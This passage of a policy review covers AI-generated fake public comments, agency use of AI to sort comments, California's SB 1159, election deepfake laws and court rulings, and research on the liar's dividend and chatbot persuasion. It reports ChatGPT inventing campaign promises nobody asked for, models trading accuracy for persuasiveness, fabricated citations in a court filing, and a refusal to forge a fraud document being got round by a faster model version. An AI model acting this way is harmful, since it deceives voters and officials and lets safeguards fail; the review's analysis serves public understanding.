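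This threat depends less on deception than fake comments do, because even a request that fools nobody takes up staff time. If an office with one full-time employee received 1,000 requests and spent half an hour on each, they would take 500 hours, or more than 12 weeks of that employee's work. Offices could reduce the burden by publishing the most requested records, so that they could answer many requests with a link.

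The series also raises concerns about fake feedback. Invented complaints could lead an election office to focus its voter education on the wrong problems. They could also make baseless fears of fraud seem common, which could help legislators justify stricter voting rules.

### When agencies use AI to read comments

The essay presents AI as a promising way to help officials handle all this mail. It cites an estimate that many congressional offices spend about half of their staff resources on communication with constituents. In an audit of local housing bodies, around 40 percent of questions about how to apply for public housing got no reply. AI could sort and summarize messages, draft answers and help people understand a proposed rule. The GovLab's *Conversing with Congress* describes experiments by Kreps and Maurice Jakesch in which AI-assisted replies increased constituents' trust. But a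 summary can be wrong or biased, and officials could use AI to write justifications for a decision they had already made, without anyone reading the comments.

Federal agencies have since begun to use such tools. Lee (2026), in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*, reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses generative AI to classify each comment as supporting a rule, opposing it or neutral. The Department of Transportation uses AI to categorize comments and detect their sentiment. The Environmental Protection Agency has been preparing a tool to pick out "substantive material", according to the National Law Review. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, notes that agencies could also use AI to draft rules and respond to comments.

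A tool that tallies support and opposition encourages officials to count comments, which would help someone who submits a million fake ones. The EPA's tool is closer to what the law requires, but if it misses an important argument, the agency may fail to answer that argument and give opponents grounds to sue. The tool could also work against one hope expressed in the essay, that AI would lead regulators to pay more attention to comments about values.

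Kriner, Panditharatne and Weiner wanted binding standards for accuracy and bias, human supervision, and disclosure of how agencies use AI. They expected President Biden's since-repealed executive order to support this work. The EPA does not classify its comment tool as high impact, though it could affect which arguments staff read.

### Checking who is speaking

The essay's first defense against fake comments is to verify that a human is submitting them. Regulations.gov does this with reCAPTCHA, a checkbox test that also analyzes the user's behavior. The authors acknowledge that reCAPTCHA can obstruct people with visual impairments, that it collects personal data, and that AI may defeat it. A more basic problem is that it doesn't establish who the human is, so a paid worker with a list of stolen names would pass.

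A confirmation email would help more against stolen identities, because the real owner of an email address could object. The FCC had such a system in 2017, but Hitlin and colleagues could confirm its use for only 3 percent of comments. A confirmation email would also not stop fraudsters who supply their own addresses. In Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*, the planner Kelly Hickler suggests asking only for small details such as a ZIP code, to avoid discouraging residents, though stolen mailing lists usually include ZIP codes too.

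Public hearings make it much harder to invent participants, at least when everyone attends in person. The essay concedes that attendees are rarely representative of the public. As Hickler points out, online comments allow people with disabilities, shift work or children to care for to take part, and a return to in-person hearings could exclude them again.

Surveys of known constituents, such as people who receive a particular benefit, are probably the best protection against fake public opinion. The government chooses whom to ask, so a fraudster can't volunteer answers. But surveys are a poor way to discover flaws the agency never thought to ask about, and they miss eligible people the program has failed to reach.

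### A person helped by AI and an invented person

The essay also recommends letting agencies disregard comments and records requests when strong evidence shows that someone used bots to send them fraudulently. This power would cover automated submissions that misrepresent how many people are behind them, but not submissions from people who use AI to help them write or form letters that real people endorse. Senders would get notice and a chance to appeal. These protections matter because software that claims to detect AI writing has often misclassified the work of non-native English speakers, and an agency could abuse the power by discarding criticism.

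Dooling and Livermore (2021) warned in *Bot-Generated Comments on Government Proposals Could Be Useful Someday* that exaggerated fears could prevent the development of tools that improve public participation. Their view makes sense when officials weigh the arguments in comments, because an agency should want to know about a real error in its cost estimate even if a computer found it. It is less persuasive when officials use comments to gauge how many people care.

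Even honest use of AI can overwhelm a government office. Objector, a British service, scans planning applications and writes objections for residents within minutes. Its founders built it after spending, by their estimate, hundreds of hours on one planning dispute. The essay's distinction would rightly protect their customers, but planning offices would have no more time to read the letters.

California's governor signed a law making a similar distinction on 30 September 2026. According to GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), AI systems do not count as "persons" entitled to request records, speak at public meetings or comment on state rules. People may use AI for their own participation if its volume and frequency are "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person". The law also prohibits knowingly using AI to pretend that a real human has contacted an agency. The final votes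 were 74–0 and 37–0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026).

Two civil liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, had opposed the bill. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026), an analysis from June, they argued that it would create barriers to participation without doing much about fraud. A later amendment added the protection for people who use AI and the ban on impersonation, which partly answers the objection. But the volume limit is vague, and a journalist who uses AI to prepare hundreds of legitimate requests could exceed it.

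The law also has two practical gaps. It lets agencies use detection tools that another California law requires AI companies to provide, but those tools cover images, audio and video, so they won't identify a machine-written email. And its new ban on impersonation applies only to people who use AI. If CiviClick's denial is true, the ban would not have covered the South Coast emails, even if every sender's name had been used without permission.

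## Political advertising, deepfakes and false claims of fakery

Three essays in the series deal with the messages politicians send to voters. LaChapelle and Tucker wrote theirs from the point of view of campaigns. They noted that recent research raises doubts about how well campaigns persuade anyone, and that most digital campaigning tries instead to get supporters to donate or vote. These appeals work best when each group hears about its own concerns, such as schools for parents or infrastructure for rural voters. Large campaigns pay digital teams to write these messages, and LaChapelle and Tucker argued that AI could let small campaigns compete.

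Anyone can use a chatbot, but investment in specialized campaign software is uneven. Schneier on Security's *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* (2025) reported that Startup Caucus, a Republican-aligned investor, had announced only one investment since 2022, of $50,000, while Democratic-aligned funders worked on a much larger scale. But announced investments may be a poor guide to the technology a campaign uses. In 2016 the Trump campaign seemed to neglect data and digital advertising but relied on both.

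### Bland text and invented promises

ChatGPT wrote an advertisement for LaChapelle and Tucker's fictional candidate. Some of its phrases, such as "a brighter future" and "together, we can make a difference", would suit almost anyone running for office. It also included promises to create local jobs and lower prescription drug costs, neither of which was in the prompt. Although the prompt was politically neutral, the advertisement called for a "Vote for Progress" and supported a pathway to citizenship for immigrants, so a conservative campaign could not have used it.

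The invented promises are the most serious fault, because a campaign may send out hundreds of versions that nobody on its staff has read. Different groups could receive contradictory promises. LaChapelle and Tucker warned that a campaign could face legal trouble for raising money under false pretenses if its advertisement used an invented promise to get a donation.

They expected market forces to correct much of this. Social media companies need to hold users' attention, so their systems favor engaging advertisements over dull ones, which annoy people. Campaigns that rely on generic text would get less for their money and learn to do better.

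This is a good argument about blandness. It also partly answers the concern about political bias, since a conservative campaign would soon notice that its supporters ignored a "Vote for Progress" slogan. But it does not work for false promises. If 2 percent of viewers click on an honest advertisement and 3 percent click on one that invents a plan for cheaper medicine, a system that rewards engagement will favor the false one. The platform counts clicks within seconds, while voters find out the promise was false long after the election, if ever. Fundraising emails don't pass through such a system.

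Two sets of experiments from December 2025 add to this doubt. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*), Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models. The models were most persuasive when they filled their answers with factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Tailoring arguments to each person added little, which weakens the case that AI is useful for targeting.

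In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, published in *Nature*, Lin and colleagues tested chatbots on voters in real elections. Before the 2024 presidential election, a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect earlier studies found for campaign advertisements. A chatbot that argued for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points. In Canada and Poland, opposing voters moved by about 10 points. However, the participants had agreed to take part in a study, whereas a real campaign would first have to persuade opposing voters to talk to its chatbot.

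### What to label and what to ban

Weiner and Norden wanted rules for deliberately deceptive images, audio and video that would convince a reasonable person that something happened when it did not. The rules would not cover cruder distortions, such as attack advertisements in which opponents darkened Barack Obama's skin. Those advertisements changed his appearance but did not invent an event, and Weiner and Norden thought limits on such editing would be harder to defend in court.

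Since the Constitution protects many lies, Weiner and Norden first asked what could justify a restriction. They considered two reasons the strongest. One is that voters need accurate information to choose between candidates, which the Supreme Court has long accepted as grounds for making advertisers disclose who paid. The other is that elections need protection from fakes that give the wrong voting date or show fraud that never took place. They were more cautious about shielding candidates and election workers from abuse, because libel law already offers some protection. They were most doubtful about rules meant to improve political debate in general, since rules that broad could easily restrict sincere opinion.

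Weiner and Norden proposed requiring labels on paid campaign advertisements that contain convincing fakes. Federal campaign finance law already has special rules for broadcast advertisements that depict a candidate within 30 days of a primary or 60 days of a general election, and they suggested a similar rule that would also cover online advertisements. They would ban fakes meant to keep people from voting, and saw a strong case for banning false evidence of crimes that is meant to discredit an election result. They also thought lawmakers could defend barring campaigns from spreading deepfakes of their opponents. In their view, broader bans should apply only shortly before an election, and news coverage, parody and satire should be exempt.

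Labels are easier to defend because they let people speak, but they are easy to get around. Before Slovakia's 2023 election, some deepfake recordings were 20 seconds long and didn't disclose that they were AI-generated until 15 seconds in. People can also cut the label off a video before sharing it.

Critics object to bans because officials must decide which political speech is deceptive, and they may judge their opponents more harshly than their friends. A rival can also answer a false video with the true one. When the Federal Election Commission considered a rule on deepfakes in 2023, one Republican commissioner argued, according to LSE, that it "would wrongly chill expression that's protected under the First Amendment". In September 2024 the commission decided not to write a new rule. It said its existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation by candidates already applied to AI, but that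 ban is narrow.

### The state laws in court

States have moved much faster. In 2024 the Center counted 19 states with laws on election deepfakes, but Norden concluded that most of the laws were so broad that they would face difficult court challenges, NBC News reported. By July 2026, 31 states had such laws, according to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content*, although courts had delayed some of them. *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, says that the most common rule is a required disclaimer.

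California has most directly tested how far states can regulate political deepfakes. Governor Gavin Newsom signed three laws on them in September 2024, soon after Elon Musk shared a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign advertisement that used a clone of her voice. One law, AB 2839, banned knowingly spreading deceptive election content in the 120 days before an election, but exempted parody if it was labeled. Christopher Kohls, who made the Harris video, sued, pointing out that a label of the required size would fill his whole screen. Judge John Mendez suspended most of the law in October 2024, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel", and struck it down in August 2025 for violating the First Amendment.

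The same month, he struck down AB 2655, which required large platforms to remove or label such content. He relied on Section 230, a federal law that generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. The third law, AB 2355, was not part of the case. It requires political committees to say when they have used AI to generate or substantially alter an advertisement, as WashU Law's *Political Media* explains.

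These decisions support Weiner and Norden's preference for rules aimed at campaigns. They also show that a labeling rule can fail in court when it applies to ordinary speakers and the label spoils a joke, so an exemption for satire needs to be unconditional.

Minnesota prohibits deepfakes meant to hurt a candidate or influence an election, even if they are labeled. Kohls challenged that law too, but a federal appeals court refused in August 2025 to suspend it, without deciding whether the ban was constitutional. The court found that Kohls lacked standing because the law did not cover his labeled parodies, and that a state legislator who had joined him had waited too long to ask for emergency relief. In the same case, an expert on misinformation who defended the law had used ChatGPT to help prepare his statement. The statement cited articles that did not exist, and the judge excluded it.

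### When it pays to call a real recording fake

Deepfakes also give politicians a new excuse. Goldstein and Lohn's essay asks when a politician would expect to gain by claiming that a real recording is fake. CSET describes their approach as an account of the expected gains "in the would-be liar's mind". A simple inequality, with notation chosen here for illustration, expresses the choice. The lie pays if

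p × G > q × C

Here p is the chance that voters believe the denial, and G is the support it saves if they do. The chance that someone proves the recording real is q, and C is the support the politician would then lose.

Suppose a politician's false denial would save 4 points of support if voters believed it, and there is a 30 percent chance that they would. The expected gain is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 points. If exposure would lose the politician 2 points and has a 50 percent chance of happening, the expected loss is 0.5 × 2 = 1 point. The expected gain is larger, so a politician who cared only about votes would lie.

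Each of Goldstein and Lohn's three remedies changes part of this calculation. Stronger norms increase the loss from being caught. If donors and party leaders abandoned proven liars, and C rose to 3 points, the expected loss would be 1.5 points and honesty would be the better choice. Content provenance (technical records of where a recording came from and how it was changed) raises the chance of exposure. At 80 percent, the expected loss would be 1.6 points. More discerning voters would believe the denial less often. If p fell to 20 percent, the expected gain would be 0.8 points.

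The last remedy can easily backfire. Voters who learn that any recording might be fake, but not how to judge which ones are, will believe more false denials. If p rose to 50 percent, the expected gain would be 2 points, and the lie would be worth telling even with the better provenance technology. A lie told the evening before an election might also have only a 10 percent chance of being exposed before people vote. The expected loss would then be 0.2 points, and the lie would be worth telling if p were above 5 percent.

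Provenance also helps less with secret recordings, which are often the most damaging. A whistleblower's old phone may not attach a secure record of origin, and the whistleblower may want to remove identifying data. A politician could then cite the missing record as evidence of a fake. California's AI Transparency Act, in force since August 2026, requires AI companies to mark the images their tools make. Norden told Tech Policy Press that the act doesn't require one company's tools to read another's marks. Even a universal marking system would identify fakes, while a journalist with a genuine recording needs to prove that it is real.

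In August 2024, Trump claimed that Harris's campaign had used AI to fake a photograph of a large crowd at Detroit's airport. Thousands of people had seen the crowd and journalists had taken their own pictures, as the Atlantic Council (2024) pointed out. The claim was certain to be exposed as false, but this seems to have done Trump little harm among his supporters. Better provenance cannot deter such lies if exposure carries no penalty.

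### Do false claims of fakery work?

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested the idea in five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants learned from a transcript or video about a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two from each party, had made an offensive or embarrassing remark. The researchers then showed them an invented response from the politician. In one version, the politician said that nobody can know what is true with so much misinformation around. In another, the politician blamed political opponents.

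Both responses worked against written reports, raising support by an average of 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations compared with silence. These effects are modest, but large for a single statement. In the first experiment, the share of participants who said they would not support the politician fell from 44 percent to between 32 and 34 percent. Even members of the opposing party became somewhat less hostile. The false claims also worked better than an apology. They did not reduce trust in the media, which was already low.

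False claims of fakery mostly failed against video. Two of the experiments tested both responses on video, and only one of these four tests found a significant gain. In that test, in November 2022, the politician blamed opponents and gained 0.14 standard deviations. By then only 8 percent of participants had never heard of deepfakes, compared with 22 percent in the first experiment, so familiarity may have made the excuse more believable. The test also came just after the midterm elections, when partisan feelings were strong. Schiff and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right.

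The text results reveal less about AI than the term "liar's dividend" suggests. Politicians have always been able to call a newspaper story false, and the experiments showed only that claiming misinformation was at least as effective as a plain denial. They also mostly measured the gain from lying, because participants usually did not learn that the politician had lied. *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports some evidence that fact-checking can remove the benefit.

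A newer experiment found a large effect for video. In *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) showed 182 people in Germany real footage of one of two American state legislators slurring their words, and told them the legislator was allegedly drunk. Participants then read either an apology or a claim that the video was a deepfake. On a seven-point scale, the two legislators' average leadership ratings were 4.4 and 4.1 among those who read the deepfake claim, and about 3 for both among those who read the apology.

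Much of this difference may come from the apology, which confirmed a damaging accusation. Participants who read the false claim did rate the video as more likely to be manipulated, but this accounted for only about a sixth of the difference in leadership ratings. The experiment had no group in which the legislator stayed silent, so it shows that a deepfake claim can work better than a confession, but not whether it works better than saying nothing. Most participants were students, and few would have known the legislators.

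### The deepfakes of 2024

Researchers found fewer election deepfakes in 2024 than these fears had suggested. One archive holds 71 examples. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan studied 78 cases that the magazine *WIRED* had collected from elections around the world. They judged that half involved no intent to deceive. For example, a candidate who had lost his voice used a clone of it to speak to voters, and journalists in Venezuela used AI presenters to protect themselves from the government. Kapoor and Narayanan also estimated that people could have made most of the deceptive examples cheaply without AI.

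They concluded that the demand for misinformation matters more than the supply. *Don't Panic Yet*, by Felix Simon and Sacha Altay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, takes a similar view. It compares predictions such as a "tech-enabled Armageddon" with the record of 2023 and 2024, and finds that AI influenced elections far less than predicted. People have limited attention, so more false content does not mean that they see more of it. Those who seek out misinformation already have plenty. Political persuasion is also difficult for both humans and machines.

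A reader who described himself as a *WIRED* contributor raised an objection on Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. The collection includes only content that somebody recognized as AI-generated, so it would miss the most successful fakes. This seriously weakens any claim about the number of deepfakes. It matters less for the argument about their effects, because a fake that changed a national election would have had to reach a very large audience, and journalists and rival campaigns would have had strong reasons to examine it. That argument is less certain for private messages and small local races.

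The chatbot experiments of 2025 are a stronger reply because they show that AI can change some voters' minds through conversation, an effect that counts of fake images and recordings do not measure. Simon and Altay's point about attention still applies to campaigns' own chatbots, which have to attract users, but many people now ask general chatbots about politics.

In their February 2025 agenda, Panditharatne and colleagues asked whether people had exaggerated the fears and promises about AI in 2024, and answered "Yes and no". Campaigns had made misleading advertisements with deepfakes, and foreign governments had used AI to fill copycat news sites with false stories. Supporters had used AI to translate material and make memes. Panditharatne and colleagues nonetheless wrote that it "would be a stretch" to say AI had transformed the elections. They treated 2024 as a trial period and expected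 much wider use in the following years.

Like Weiner and Norden's essay, their proposals on political media would require labels for most manipulated content and ban the most harmful kinds. They added a ban on deepfakes likely to suppress votes in the 60 days before an election, such as a false image of an inaccessible polling place. Candidates would have to label their chatbots and social media bots. Large platforms would have to look for some AI-made political content, label it, and publish information about how much they carry. The ruling against AB 2655 makes it harder for states to impose such duties on platforms, so the platform rules probably depend on Congress.

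### Deepfakes in the 2026 midterms

Official party organizations used deepfakes more openly in the next election cycle. In October 2025 the committee that supports Republican Senate candidates released a video of the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer appearing to say of the government shutdown that "every day gets better for us". Schumer had said those words to a news outlet, but the footage was fake. The next month, Representative Mike Collins's Senate campaign in Georgia made a deepfake of his Democratic opponent, Senator Jon Ossoff, saying he had only seen a farm on Instagram. By April 2026 The American Prospect had published a report on the trend, titled *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026).

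The tools had also become better at producing convincing documents. When Norden's team asked ChatGPT for a federal document that showed a cover-up of election fraud, one version refused but offered a joke document from the "Department of Hypothetical Security". A faster version of ChatGPT then changed the name to the Department of Homeland Security and removed a warning. R Street had cautioned before the midterms that such rapid improvement could lead to the expected harms in 2026, although those in 2024 had been much smaller than predicted.

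The Schumer and Ossoff videos required no detection software because their makers published them under their own names. This makes them the easiest kind of deepfake to regulate. Weiner and Norden had argued that the law should at least require campaigns to label such videos, but federal law still does not. The Schumer video did carry a small label, so a federal rule would have changed little unless it also required the label to be easy to see.
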